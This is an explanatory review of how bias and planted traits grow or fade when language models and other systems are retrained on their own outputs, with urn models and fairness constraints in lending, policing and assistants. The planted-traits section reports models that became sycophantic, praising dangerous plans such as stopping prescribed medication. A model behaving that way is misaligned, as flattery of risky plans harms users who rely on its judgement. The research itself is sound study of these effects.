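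The withdrawal of users may matter less than the paper suggests. In a test with Llama 2 7B, the right-leaning share rose from 58.0% to 74.0% when the left-leaning group shrank, and to 74.6% when that group's share stayed fixed. Both loops used new articles as prompts each round. The traditional loop, which reused the old prompts, reached 70.6%, so the new prompts could explain why the right-leaning share rose faster in the loop with the shrinking group.

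The bias also grew when the model trained only partly on its own writing. In the loop with carried-over weights, the right-leaning share rose from 61.6% to 71.8% even though a different model wrote half of the synthetic text.

In another task, the models came to prefer factual answers over creative ones, and this preference grew faster when the share of creative examples shrank. But the raw scores all lay between 0.4 and 0.6, and the researchers stretched them onto a wider scale, which makes small changes look large.

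A mathematics task gave the opposite result. Here, disparity bias is the difference in accuracy between easy school problems and hard olympiad problems. This gap shrank over the rounds, but mostly because the model became worse at mathematics.

Keeping old data slowed the growth in political slant but did not move it towards an even split, although it had done so in GPT-2. A likely reason is that Ze Wang and colleagues kept a balanced set of human articles, whereas the set in this experiment leaned 60/40 to the right.

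Yaxuan Wang and colleagues also tested a sampling remedy. The model writes several continuations of each prompt, and a scoring rule selects the best by text quality and similarity to the original article's continuation. The method also generates and keeps extra examples for the poorly served group, so that this group's share of the training set is three-quarters of the other group's share of queries. The poorly served group therefore supplies 45% of the training examples when it sends 40% of queries, and 58.5% when it sends only 22%.

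This remedy reduced bias the most of the five methods tested on the news task. On the task with factual and creative answers, it came second to keeping old data. But the scoring rule in the news task compares each output with what a human journalist wrote next, and a deployed assistant usually has no such text.

### Planted traits that mostly persist or fade

The two news studies tracked a slant that the models already had. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) instead planted seven traits in models and tracked those. The traits were a mystical, emotional tone that they call "bliss", superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, a tendency to give harmful advice, and pessimism about Nvidia's shares.

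The researchers seeded each trait by fine-tuning a model on a small set of examples. They then trained each generation on text from its predecessor, usually restarting from the original model. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how strongly the trait appeared in answers to 12 questions, on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplified if its score was at least 15 points above the seeded model's in any cycle from the fourth onward.

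In one version, models with up to 32 billion parameters wrote free-form documents for the next generation, and only 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait. In the version where models answered users' questions, traits also mostly persisted or faded. The title therefore uses the word "idempotent", which describes an operation that has no further effect when repeated.

The results depended heavily on the amount of data. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers planted it with 24 examples and generated 30 or 40 answers per cycle. With 26 examples, it almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. When they generated 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, bliss stayed roughly constant.

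An urn helps explain this. Suppose half of a model's answers show a trait, and each generation copies its training data faithfully. Over four rounds, the share typically drifts by about 18 points with 30 answers per round, and by about three points with 1,000. Some small runs would pass the 15-point threshold by chance alone. The comparison is rough, because a judge's score is not a share of answers.

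Chance doesn't explain every case, however. Roe and colleagues reran settings in which a trait had amplified, keeping the same seeded model but changing the randomness in later rounds. Amplification recurred in 43 of 170 runs. Hopelessness amplified in 36 of its 60 runs, and the other traits in 7 of 110. Some seeded models evidently had a real tendency to become more hopeless.

When the researchers also replanted the trait with new randomness, only 1 of 170 runs amplified. This low count partly reflects how they planted the traits, so it exaggerates how fragile amplification is. For hopelessness, raising the number of examples from 14 to 16 turned a barely visible trait into a strong one. Many of the newly seeded models probably never acquired the trait, so the loop had nothing to amplify.

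Most amplified runs produced increasingly broken text. The superstitious model eventually wrote almost nothing but emojis, and hopeless models repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues call this a natural shield against amplification, since people would notice such a model. Sycophancy is an exception. The models that became more sycophantic wrote repetitive but fluent praise, even for dangerous plans such as stopping prescribed medication.

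### Preference training that builds on itself

Roe and colleagues found that direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, amplified the trait much more reliably. After planting the trait, they always chose an answer from the latest model and rejected one from the original model, regardless of quality. This rule stands in for users who consistently prefer newer outputs, but no real users took part.

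When each cycle continued from the previous model's weights, superstitious optimism grew under a wide range of settings. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and harmful advice barely grew. The answers still looked coherent to the judge, although sentences became much shorter by the fourth cycle. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the amplification mostly disappeared.

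A small model shows why restarting matters. Let *g* be the difference in the strength of a trait between the latest model and the original. The chosen and rejected answers differ by about this much, so suppose that training on them adds *cg* to the trait, where *c* measures how strongly the model learns from one cycle. Then

with carried-over weights: new *g* = *g* + *cg* = (1 + *c*)*g*;

with restarts: new *g* = *cg*.

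If *c* is 0.5, carrying over the weights multiplies the difference by 1.5 each cycle, or by about 7.6 over five cycles. Restarting halves the difference each cycle, leaving about 3% after five. A restarted loop can amplify the trait only if *c* is greater than 1, which means that after one cycle of training, the new model shows the trait more strongly than the model it imitates. In the experiments, the trait grew despite restarting only when training was unusually aggressive, and it stopped growing after the second cycle.

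Carrying over the weights is not enough to cause amplification. Roe and colleagues also trained a model repeatedly on its own documents without restarting, and found none. This trained the model to reproduce its current behaviour, whereas the preference pairs trained it to move further from the original.

The change in bias also depends on what the pairs favour. Yaxuan Wang and colleagues used the same training method on the news task, but chose answers only for text quality. With carried-over weights, the right-leaning share fell slightly, from 63.1% to 61.3%, and the text improved. This agrees with the theory of curation, in which a bias grows when the selection rule favours it.

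So the experiments by Roe and colleagues show what could happen if users always preferred the newest version's answers, but they don't show that real users do. Users might consistently reward flattery, as the GPT-4o episode suggests, but they might stop liking a trait once it became extreme.

### Whether bias grows before the model degrades

Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias can grow before ordinary tests detect any damage to a model, so growing bias would be an early warning of collapse. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and 27,752 human-written biographies divided equally among 28 professions.

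The model wrote biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, it received the first 30 tokens of a human biography and wrote the rest. In few-shot generation, it received three human biographies as examples and wrote a new one.

The researchers measured bias by giving the model real biographies of men and women and asking it to choose between two related professions, such as nurse and physician, for each one. The equal opportunity gap for a profession is the model's accuracy for men minus its accuracy for women. The overall figure is the square root of the average squared gap, so it doesn't show which gender the model favours. The table also gives the model's final score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which it scored 42% at the start.

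| Training text and weights | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Final MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded, carried over | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32% |
| Few-shot, carried over | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 25% |
| Seeded, restarted | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39% |
| Few-shot, restarted | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37% |
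| Human only, carried over | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – | 35% |

The last row is the most useful control, because the gap did not grow when the model kept training on the human biographies. The model-written text must therefore have contributed to the gap's growth in the other rows. But the MMLU score still fell from 42.1% to 34.6% in four rounds with human text, almost as low as the 33.8% it reached in four rounds of seeded generation. Most of that loss probably came from repeatedly training a small model on nothing but biographies, so a falling MMLU score is a poor sign of when model collapse begins.

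The order of events in the seeded loop is also less clear than the paper's conclusion suggests. In the first round, the gap grew by 2.7 points while the MMLU score barely changed. The gap then stayed level for two rounds as the MMLU score fell to 35.5%, and grew most in the fourth round. Some bias appeared before the loss of general ability, but more appeared afterwards.

Proskurina and colleagues also cite perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. It improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the seeded loop while the gap grew. But they measured it on each round's own training data, and a model can easily predict text that resembles its own writing. Perplexity also improved in the human-only loop, to 12.0, because the model kept seeing the same biographies. Neither improvement shows that the model hadn't degraded. A better test would be perplexity on human biographies the model had never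 seen.

Restarting the model changed the pattern. With seeded text, the gap jumped in the first round and then showed no clear trend, while with few-shot text it kept rising slowly. The paper describes the same first-round procedure for the restarted and carried-over loops, but their seeded results in that round were 17.5 and 15.8, so the comparison is too noisy for a final difference of a point or two to mean much.

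The seeded loops also contained a good deal of human text. In every round, the first 30 tokens of each biography came from people, and they made up almost half of an average biography. In an urn, this would be like adding many balls from outside, which could explain why the gap levelled off in the restarted loop and why the seeded model kept working longer than the few-shot model when the weights carried over.

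Because the overall gap ignores direction, it could grow through drift even if the model did not reinforce its original biases. The results for individual professions suggest that the model did reinforce some of them. In the seeded loop with carried-over weights, 14 of the 28 gaps widened in their original direction, five narrowed, eight reversed and one stayed at zero. On average, the gaps moved 3.8 points further in their original direction.

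Nurses, attorneys and filmmakers account for most of that change. The model recognised female nurses more often than male nurses, and the gap grew from 9 to 43 percentage points. For software engineers, a five-point gap in favour of women became a six-point gap in favour of men, although the paper lists this profession as an example of amplification.

Other measures of bias gave conflicting results in the same loop. The score on SoFa, a test of social stereotypes, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. On CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotypical sentences than to alternatives, the share of stereotypical choices fell slightly, from 57.8% to 55.6%. The evidence for growing bias is strongest for recognising professions, the task closest to the training data.

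### The same narrowing without retraining

An assistant can also learn from its past outputs without any change to its weights. Many assistants search the web before answering, and some of the pages they find contain text that the same assistant wrote. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, tested this kind of loop, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model reads documents before writing its answer.)

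The experiments began with web pages that commercial AI systems had cited for 1,019 questions. In each round, a model read a set of pages and answered the same question ten times. It then expanded one or more answers into online articles, which became sources for later rounds. In one design, the new articles replaced all the old sources at once. In another, one article replaced one original source per round. In the third, new articles joined the original pages in a pool, and a search tool selected the passages the model read.

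In 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%), the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. In one experiment, the share of answer pairs that paraphrased each other rose from 22% to 89%. A control without articles written by the model showed only the usual variation between answers.

The original sources led to ten different answers to a question about the best streamers on the video platform Twitch. After five rounds of replacing one source at a time, all ten answers named the same people. One streamer who had appeared in half of the original answers now appeared in all of them, while another who had often appeared was gone. When Druck and Smith repeated the simulation nine times, different streamers remained in each run.

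This is much faster than neutral drift. The question began with six sources, and if each new article had copied the view of one source at random, about three-quarters of the initial disagreement would typically remain after five replacements. The models instead cited their own articles disproportionately often, even when Druck and Smith controlled for source quality, and a single article of their own could start the collapse.

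The result resembles an urn in which a colour's chance of being drawn rises faster than its share. But the simulations leave out new articles by other people, and two of the three designs guarantee that the model receives its own output as input, so the 79.6% is not an estimate of how often real searches will collapse. The collapse is also a loss of variety, which need not favour one political side or one gender.

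### Why the results disagree

Batch size explains much of the difference between the news studies and the planted-trait studies. Most of the amplified runs that Roe and colleagues highlight used a few dozen examples per round, few enough for large random changes. Yaxuan Wang and colleagues used 5,000. In an urn refilled with that many balls, random drift would typically move a 60% share by about 1.2 percentage points in three rounds, far less than the rise they measured. Larger batches prevent large random changes but don't remove a systematic push.

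Restarting from the original model can provide such a push. It helps explain why planted traits fade, since the original model lacked them. But it can't by itself explain why GPT-2's slant rose well above the original model's level, or why the gender gap in biographies rose well above its level of 10.3 before any fine-tuning. In those loops, either the generated text must have been more biased than the text it replaced, or the model must have exaggerated the bias when it learned from the generated text.

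Starting each generation from the previous one's weights lets an existing push toward bias accumulate. This increased the growth of bias in the news study with Llama 3.1 and made a large difference in preference training. But it produced no amplification when Roe and colleagues trained a model on its own documents without selection. In the few-shot biographies, it eventually damaged the model so badly that the measured bias fell again.

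The two experiments with preference pairs show that selection determines which trait benefits. In the search experiment, the model itself favoured articles it had written.

Both news studies tested their models by always choosing the most likely next word. If two continuations are almost equally likely, a small change in the model can change which one appears. A large rise in measured bias may therefore correspond to a much smaller rise in the bias users would see at a normal sampling temperature.

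The table sets the main results beside the urn that each most resembles.

| Experiment | Result | Closest urn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without human articles in training | Slant grew and then levelled off | The leading colour's chance exceeds its share, up to a ceiling |
| GPT-2 with human articles | Slant moved towards the human mix | Balls from outside |
| News with a shrinking group | Slant grew, faster with carried-over weights | Unequal additions |
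| Planted traits, restarted | Most persisted or faded, and a few small runs jumped | Constant-size urn, with some balls from the original model |
| Planted traits, continual preference training | Traits grew steadily in most settings | The chance of a draw rises faster than the share |
| Seeded biographies, restarted | The gap jumped once and then showed no clear trend | Balls from outside, with a fixed error in copying |
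| Few-shot biographies, carried over | The gap grew and then shrank | None whose next move depends only on the present gap |
| Assistants reading their own articles | Answers converged, with different survivors in each run | The chance of a draw rises faster than the share |

No row matches the standard Pólya urn. Most of these loops replaced their old data, so the share had little chance to settle anyway. The non-monotonic path of the few-shot biographies also conflicts with the simplest version of iterated learning, which predicts that a model's prior biases grow steadily. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their measure of sentence structure.

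Most developers probably don't replace all their data between model versions. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, reviewed public descriptions of how companies trained successive versions of the Llama, GPT and Phi models. They found that developers reuse old data and add new material, and argue that training on a limited sample from this growing collection is the most realistic way to model this process. For Llama 4, the new material included information from Meta's products and services. Experiments that discard all data after each round therefore probably show faster changes than training that reuses old data would.

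## Whether parity constraints at retraining are enough

A company could respond to growing bias by removing it each time it retrains its model. One way is a static parity constraint, which equalises a measured quantity between groups at retraining but doesn't account for what happens before the next retraining. In an urn, such a constraint reliably controls the measured share but not other traits that users favour. In some models of lending, it harms the people it is meant to protect.

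### Data, outputs or errors

A developer can balance the training data, the outputs or the errors. For the assistant, balanced data could mean 500 answers in style A and 500 in style B. Equal output rates (demographic parity) could mean recommending engineering careers to women as often as to men. Equal error rates could mean recognising male nurses as reliably as female ones.

Parity in error rates can be defined in several ways. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) describes equalised odds, which requires two groups to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Equality of opportunity is a weaker constraint. In lending, it requires only that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan in both groups.

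Chouldechova and Roth (2018) explain in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* that these rules are popular because a developer can satisfy and check them without assumptions about the data. But the rules can conflict with each other. If 60% of one group and 40% of another would repay, a bank that predicts repayment perfectly makes no errors in either group but approves the first group more often.

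### What a reset achieves

When new logs replace old ones, users who pick style A over style B 55% of the time raise A's share from 50% to over 90% in 22 rounds. A developer can prevent this by trimming every log to equal numbers of A and B answers before retraining. If the model copies its data faithfully, each version writes A half the time, and users' choices raise A's share of the log to 52.5%. Trimming restores the 50% share before the next retraining, so A's expected share of the log never exceeds 52.5%.

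The reset also stops drift, because chance shifts in the share no longer add up from round to round. In a log of 1,000 answers, such a shift is typically about 1.6 percentage points.

A parity constraint even helps when users' tastes follow the assistant. If tastes move a tenth of the way towards what users see in each round, balanced answers reduce a 55% preference to 52.5% in about seven rounds. If tastes are fixed, though, the developer can never stop trimming, because A would pass 90% within 22 rounds of the last reset.

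### Traits that nobody balances

The reset changes the contents of the urn but not the reinforcement rule. Suppose half of the assistant's answers flatter the user, equally often in both styles, and users pick a flattering answer over a plain one 55% of the time. Trimming the log by style doesn't change the proportion of flattery, so flattering answers exceed 90% of the total after about 22 rounds, even though every audit of style shows a perfect balance.

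The unmeasured trait can also vary within the category that the developer protects. Style B answers are all hedged, but some contain many caveats and others only one. If users prefer the lightly hedged ones by the same margin, those come to dominate style B in about the same time. Half of all answers still count as B, but most of those B answers now read much like A.

Balancing more traits soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no traits have 1,024 possible combinations, so a log of 1,000 answers can't contain an example of each. Chouldechova and Roth describe methods that enforce parity across very many subgroups at once, but someone still has to choose which features define them.

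Balanced training data also doesn't guarantee balanced outputs. For example, after GPT-2 trained on politically balanced news, 53.7% of the articles it generated leaned right. Rebalancing the data every round would probably have prevented the later rise in that share, but not the initial jump. The developer could include fewer right-leaning articles until the outputs were balanced, but would have to readjust the mix whenever the training method changed.

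### When equality is the wrong target

In the Oakland policing example, the busiest neighbourhood should get 56.7% of patrols. Equal patrols would miss that by 6.7 points, which is much better than sending every patrol to one place. The urn in which residents' reports had half the weight did better still, missing by about three points.

An equal rate can also hurt people directly. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study a bank whose loans change borrowers' credit scores. People who repay gain points and people who default lose them. The average change in a group's score is the sum, over all scores *x*, of

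(share of the group with score *x*) × (chance of a loan at *x*) × (expected change for a borrower at *x*).

In an invented example of what can go wrong, a repaid loan raises the borrower's score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150, so a loan raises the score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it profits on average only if that chance is above 80%. A tenth of the applicants belong to a disadvantaged group.

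| Chance of repaying | Disadvantaged group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 70% |
| 70% | 20% | 0% |
| 40% | 60% | 30% |

The next table shows how the most profitable policy under each rule affects the disadvantaged group, and compares it with the policy that would raise the group's average score the most.

| Rule | Members who get a loan | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 20% | +10.5 |
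| Equal approval rates | 70% | −6 |
| Equality of opportunity | 78% | −10.6 |
| Largest gain for the group | 40% | +12 |

The bank could also satisfy the constraints by lending less to the other group. But that group supplies most of the profit, so the bank prefers to make bad loans to the smaller group. The outcome depends heavily on the numbers. If only 40% of the other group were good risks, equal approval rates would give the disadvantaged group its best possible result.

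Liu and colleagues prove that either constraint can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, and that neither constraint is always better than the other. They find that the constraints do harm in fewer cases if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay. Their model covers a single round and assumes that being refused a loan doesn't affect a person's score.

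Later work simulated many rounds. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues used Google's *ML-fairness-gym*, a set of components for such simulations, to study several standard problems, including lending. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) cites their finding that analysing one step can fail to predict long-term behaviour, even with two groups and a fixed pool of applicants.

*Simulating Eutopia* simulates lending in which people react to the bank's decisions. Objectives based on equality of opportunity left a fifth to a quarter of each group without any loans, and the disadvantaged group's access kept shrinking. Only one objective kept the results fair between groups, within groups and over time, and it measured what happened to people rather than what the bank decided.

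A policy that is fair in the long run can also fail an early audit. In simulations based on credit scores, *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) found large gaps between groups in lending and repayment during the first 20 steps. The gaps then nearly closed.

These disagreements partly reflect different assumptions about how people respond. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, the survey that uses urns to study changing bias, describes research in which the same static rules sometimes reduced inequality and sometimes increased it. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* reports similar results from a 2020 conference paper. In that paper, acceptance can either give people a "leg-up" that improves their qualifications or reduce their motivation to stay qualified, and the constraint helps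 only when the first effect is stronger.

Chouldechova and Roth conclude that most such models are too sensitive to their assumptions to guide decisions. That seems fair. The models are good reason to doubt that parity is always safe, but a particular company can't use them to determine whether parity will do harm.

### Groups that leave between retrainings

Users who get poor answers may leave before the next retraining. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model a group's size as

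users next round = (users now) × (fraction who stay) + (new users).

One of their examples can be read as an assistant with a single formality setting. Half the users want it at −1 (casual) and half at 1 (formal). A user's loss is the squared distance between the setting and what the user wants, and the user stays with probability *e*^(−loss). The company chooses the setting that minimizes average loss, which is the average of the settings its current users want. With equal groups, that is 0. Everyone then has a loss of 1, and 37% of each group stays. Both groups supply the same amount of data and have equal errors, so an auditor would find nothing wrong.

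But this balance is unstable. If chance gives the formal group 51% of the users, the setting moves slightly towards formal. More formal users then stay and more casual users leave, so the imbalance grows by about 10% per round. Even if equal numbers of new users join each group, the formal group makes up 90% of all users after about 50 rounds. By then, 96% of formal users stay each round, compared with 4% of casual users.

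A parity constraint would work here if it were applied at every retraining. If the developer knew who belonged to which group and gave both groups equal weight each time, the setting would stay at 0 and chance imbalances would fade. A developer who had audited only the first version would have seen no need for the constraint.

Companies often don't know which group each user belongs to. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore propose distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst average loss over many reweightings of the data. In practice, training focuses on examples with large losses and ignores those the model already handles well. In a simulated classification task, accuracy for the minority group collapsed after about 300 rounds of ordinary training in most runs, but stayed at about 80% with the robust method.

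They also tested autocomplete systems on people recruited online, who retyped tweets in African-American or standard American English. When the African-American tweets were in the minority, the robust method raised median satisfaction with the system on those tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the proportion who said they would keep using it rose from 70% to 85%. These responses came from real people, but the researchers only simulated how user numbers would change over time. The method also can't easily distinguish a poorly served minority from spam, since both produce large losses.

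Average quality can improve as a group leaves, so it is a poor warning sign. In the formality example, the average loss falls from 1 to 0.36 by the time the casual group has shrunk to 10%. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) makes the same point about accuracy, which can rise because a shrinking minority counts for less in the average.

Parity may not last even without departures. In the simple model of *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), chance separates two equally advantaged groups for a while before they come back together. If one group has a very small advantage, the separation can become permanent. The paper concludes that a developer can never stop checking for fairness.

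### Measures that fail after deployment

A model can also stop satisfying a constraint because people act on its predictions. Mishler and Dalmasso simulate a model that predicts which loan applicants will become homeowners. Low-income applicants have a 30% chance of becoming homeowners without a loan and an 81% chance with one, and at first 30% of them get a loan. The model predicts that no low-income applicant will become a homeowner, which is correct for 55% of them in both groups.

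Lenders then decide to help one group and approve, say, 90% of its low-income applicants. The prediction is now correct for only 24% of them, but still for 55% in the other group, even though neither the model nor the applicants have changed. Error rates can shift for the same reason. Demographic parity still holds as long as the population stays the same, because it depends only on the predictions.

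Retraining can make the problem worse. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a hospital that follows up with patients a model flags as likely to be readmitted. If the follow-up works, the patient stays healthy, and the useful warning looks like a mistake in the next training set. Mishler and Dalmasso recommend comparing predictions with what would have happened without the intervention, although nobody can observe this directly.

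Missing data can hide a gap between groups. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Everyone known to have repaid therefore got a loan, so if the bank checks equality of opportunity using only these records, both groups have a 100% approval rate. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that this measured gap is always zero, whatever the true gap is.

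Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When the bank compares how many people in each group could repay, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

measured gap = true gap + *r*₁*ε*₁ − *r*₀*ε*₀,

where *r* is the share of a group that the bank rejects and *ε* is the average overestimate of the rejected applicants' ability to repay. If the bank rejects 60% of one group and 20% of the other, and overestimates both by 10 points, the measured gap is off by four points. That is enough to hide a real four-point disadvantage in the first group. An assistant's developer has a similar blind spot, because the log contains reactions only to answers that the assistant gave.

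### Correcting for exposure

Ensign and colleagues change how the policing system turns patrols into data. Their correction discards a discovered incident with a probability equal to the share of patrols that go to its neighbourhood. Let *x* be the first neighbourhood's share of patrols, and let *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ be the chances that a patrol discovers an incident in each neighbourhood. The average number of records added per patrol is then

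first neighbourhood: *x* × *λ*₁ × (1 − *x*)

second neighbourhood: (1 − *x*) × *λ*₂ × *x*.

Both lines contain *x*(1 − *x*), so the new records arrive in the ratio *λ*₁ to *λ*₂ regardless of how the department divides its patrols. The records therefore converge to the true ratio of crime rates rather than to a complete takeover by one area.

Suppose 90% of patrols go to the first neighbourhood and the rest go to the second, and a patrol discovers an incident 10% of the time in either place. Out of 1,000 patrols, 900 go to the first neighbourhood and find 90 incidents, while 100 go to the second and find 10. The department discards 90% of the records from the first neighbourhood and 10% of those from the second, which leaves nine from each.

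The correction discards 82 of the 100 records, so it works slowly when patrols are very uneven. If the department already has 1,000 records split 90/10, it needs about 31,000 more patrols to bring the first neighbourhood's share down to 70%.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects the same imbalance without discarding anything. It weights each record by one divided by the chance that a patrol would visit its neighbourhood. The 90 incidents count as 90/0.9 = 100 and the 10 incidents as 10/0.1 = 100. But the second estimate is much less certain, because it relies on ten records. Its standard error is about 31, compared with 10 for the first. The method fails for a neighbourhood that patrols never visit.

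Valdrighi and colleagues reduce this uncertainty by pooling data from all earlier versions of a policy. If each of five successive versions has a 10% chance of accepting a certain kind of applicant, the chance that at least one of them accepts is 41%. Dividing by 0.41 gives much steadier estimates than dividing by 0.1.

When Ensign and colleagues filtered the data they gave PredPol in this way, its predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct rates. They assumed in that simulation that patrols discover crime at its true rate. Chouldechova and Roth caution that the real relationship between crime, policing and arrests is often unknown and very hard to infer from data.

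People's willingness to report problems also affects exposure. In *Scaling the Queue*, Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026) designed a system that prioritises complaints about buildings in New York and rewards equal treatment per complaint. They acknowledge that it inherits differences in reporting. Earlier research found that some neighbourhoods report the same problem three times faster than others. If one neighbourhood also filed three times as many complaints as another about equally serious problems, equal treatment per complaint would give it three times the attention.

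Duplicate reports offer a way to measure the difference. Once a resident reports a fallen tree, the city knows it is there, so the rate of further reports shows how readily people in that area report problems.

### Which corrections work for an assistant

The exposure correction also works when users choose between two answers. Ensign and colleagues describe their rule as drawing a second ball and adding to the urn only if the two colours differ. An assistant that offers two answers has already made both draws, so the developer can apply the rule by training only on choices between an answer in style A and one in style B.

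If users pick A 55% of the time in these mixed pairs, A makes up 55% of the training data, whatever its share was before. A's share then stays at 55% instead of approaching 100%, so the assistant reflects the users' preferences without amplifying them. In the earlier case where 70% of users strongly favour A and 30% strongly favour B, A's share settles at 66%.

The correction still covers only the trait the developer labels. The next table assumes that users prefer style A and flattery by the same 55% margin, that the two traits are unrelated, and that new data replaces old.

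| Treatment of the log | A's long-run share of answers | Flattery's long-run share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Trim to equal numbers of A and B | 50% | 100% |
| Keep only choices between A and B | 55% | 100% |
| Make 20% of the training set human answers, half with each trait | 60% | 60% |

Reference data is the only option here that limits flattery, because its human answers dilute a trait even if the developer hasn't identified it. Restarting from the original weights can also limit unmeasured traits, if the original model lacked them.

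Exposure is harder to define when users rate single answers. The developer would need the chance that the assistant answers that question in style A, which may differ greatly from its overall share of A answers. Asking the model the same question 100 times gives a rough estimate. But if the true chance is 1%, about 37% of such sets of 100 answers will contain no A answers, and the developer can't compute a weight by dividing by an estimated chance of zero.

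A language model gives a probability for every exact text, so weighting each text by the inverse of its probability would avoid the need for labels. But the weights would be very uneven. If two 100-token answers had average probabilities of 50% and 45% per token, the less likely one would count about 38,000 times as much, so a few unusual answers would dominate the training.

The developer can instead choose the style at random for some questions, so that each style's chance of appearing is known. If a coin toss decides the style for 5% of questions, each style has a 50% chance of appearing in those answers, and the developer can compare their ratings directly. But some users will get answers that the assistant would otherwise have judged worse, and Chouldechova and Roth point out that this burden may fall mainly on one group.

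Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, test a remedy that doesn't require exposure probabilities. They find that performance and fairness can both decline when successive generations of models are trained on earlier models' outputs. Their remedy is algorithmic reparation, which deliberately uses machine learning to redress past disadvantage instead of treating the data as neutral. They simulate it by choosing representative training batches, the small sets of examples a network learns from at each step. In these simulations, reparation made both the models and the data fairer.

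For the groups it covers, this method does change the urn's rule, because a group's influence on the next model no longer depends on its share of the log. It would be easy to use on a language model if the developer can identify the groups. But if a group supplies 10% of the log and half of every batch, training repeats each of its examples nine times as often as each majority example, and the model may memorise them. The method also can't help a group that has disappeared from the log, because there are no examples to repeat.

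### What to measure between retrainings

A developer who balances the log should record its composition before each reset, because the balanced data doesn't show how far the log had moved since the last one. That movement shows how strongly the loop is still pushing the log away from balance. In the 55% example, the log moves by 2.5 points each round, which is hard to distinguish from the 1.6 points expected by chance in a single log of 1,000 answers. Averaging over ten rounds reduces the chance error to half a point, which makes the 2.5-point shift clear.

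The developer also needs to know how many users each group has, how often they come back and how often they rate answers. If it doesn't record group membership, it could survey a random sample of users, including some who never leave ratings. The survey would also help distinguish a change in users' opinions from a change in which users express them.

The developer should test each new version on a fixed set of questions, at the temperature users will get, and check the answers for traits that the constraint doesn't cover. The biography experiment by Proskurina and colleagues showed that a general quality score can't replace this check.

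Some effects appear only after people act on the answers. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods that estimate these delayed effects from later data and use the estimates as a training signal. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) makes the delayed effect a constraint, which a developer can combine with a static one. Both approaches require tracking what happens to users, such as whether people who got career advice found work.

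Developers can also test a constraint in simulation before they deploy it. *FairSense* (2025) does this for lending, opioid risk scores and policing, varying the settings to see which most affect long-term fairness. In the policing simulation, one important factor was how well officers discovered crime outside the hot spot. A simulation is only as reliable as its model of how people behave, so developers would still have to compare its predictions with the logs from each round.
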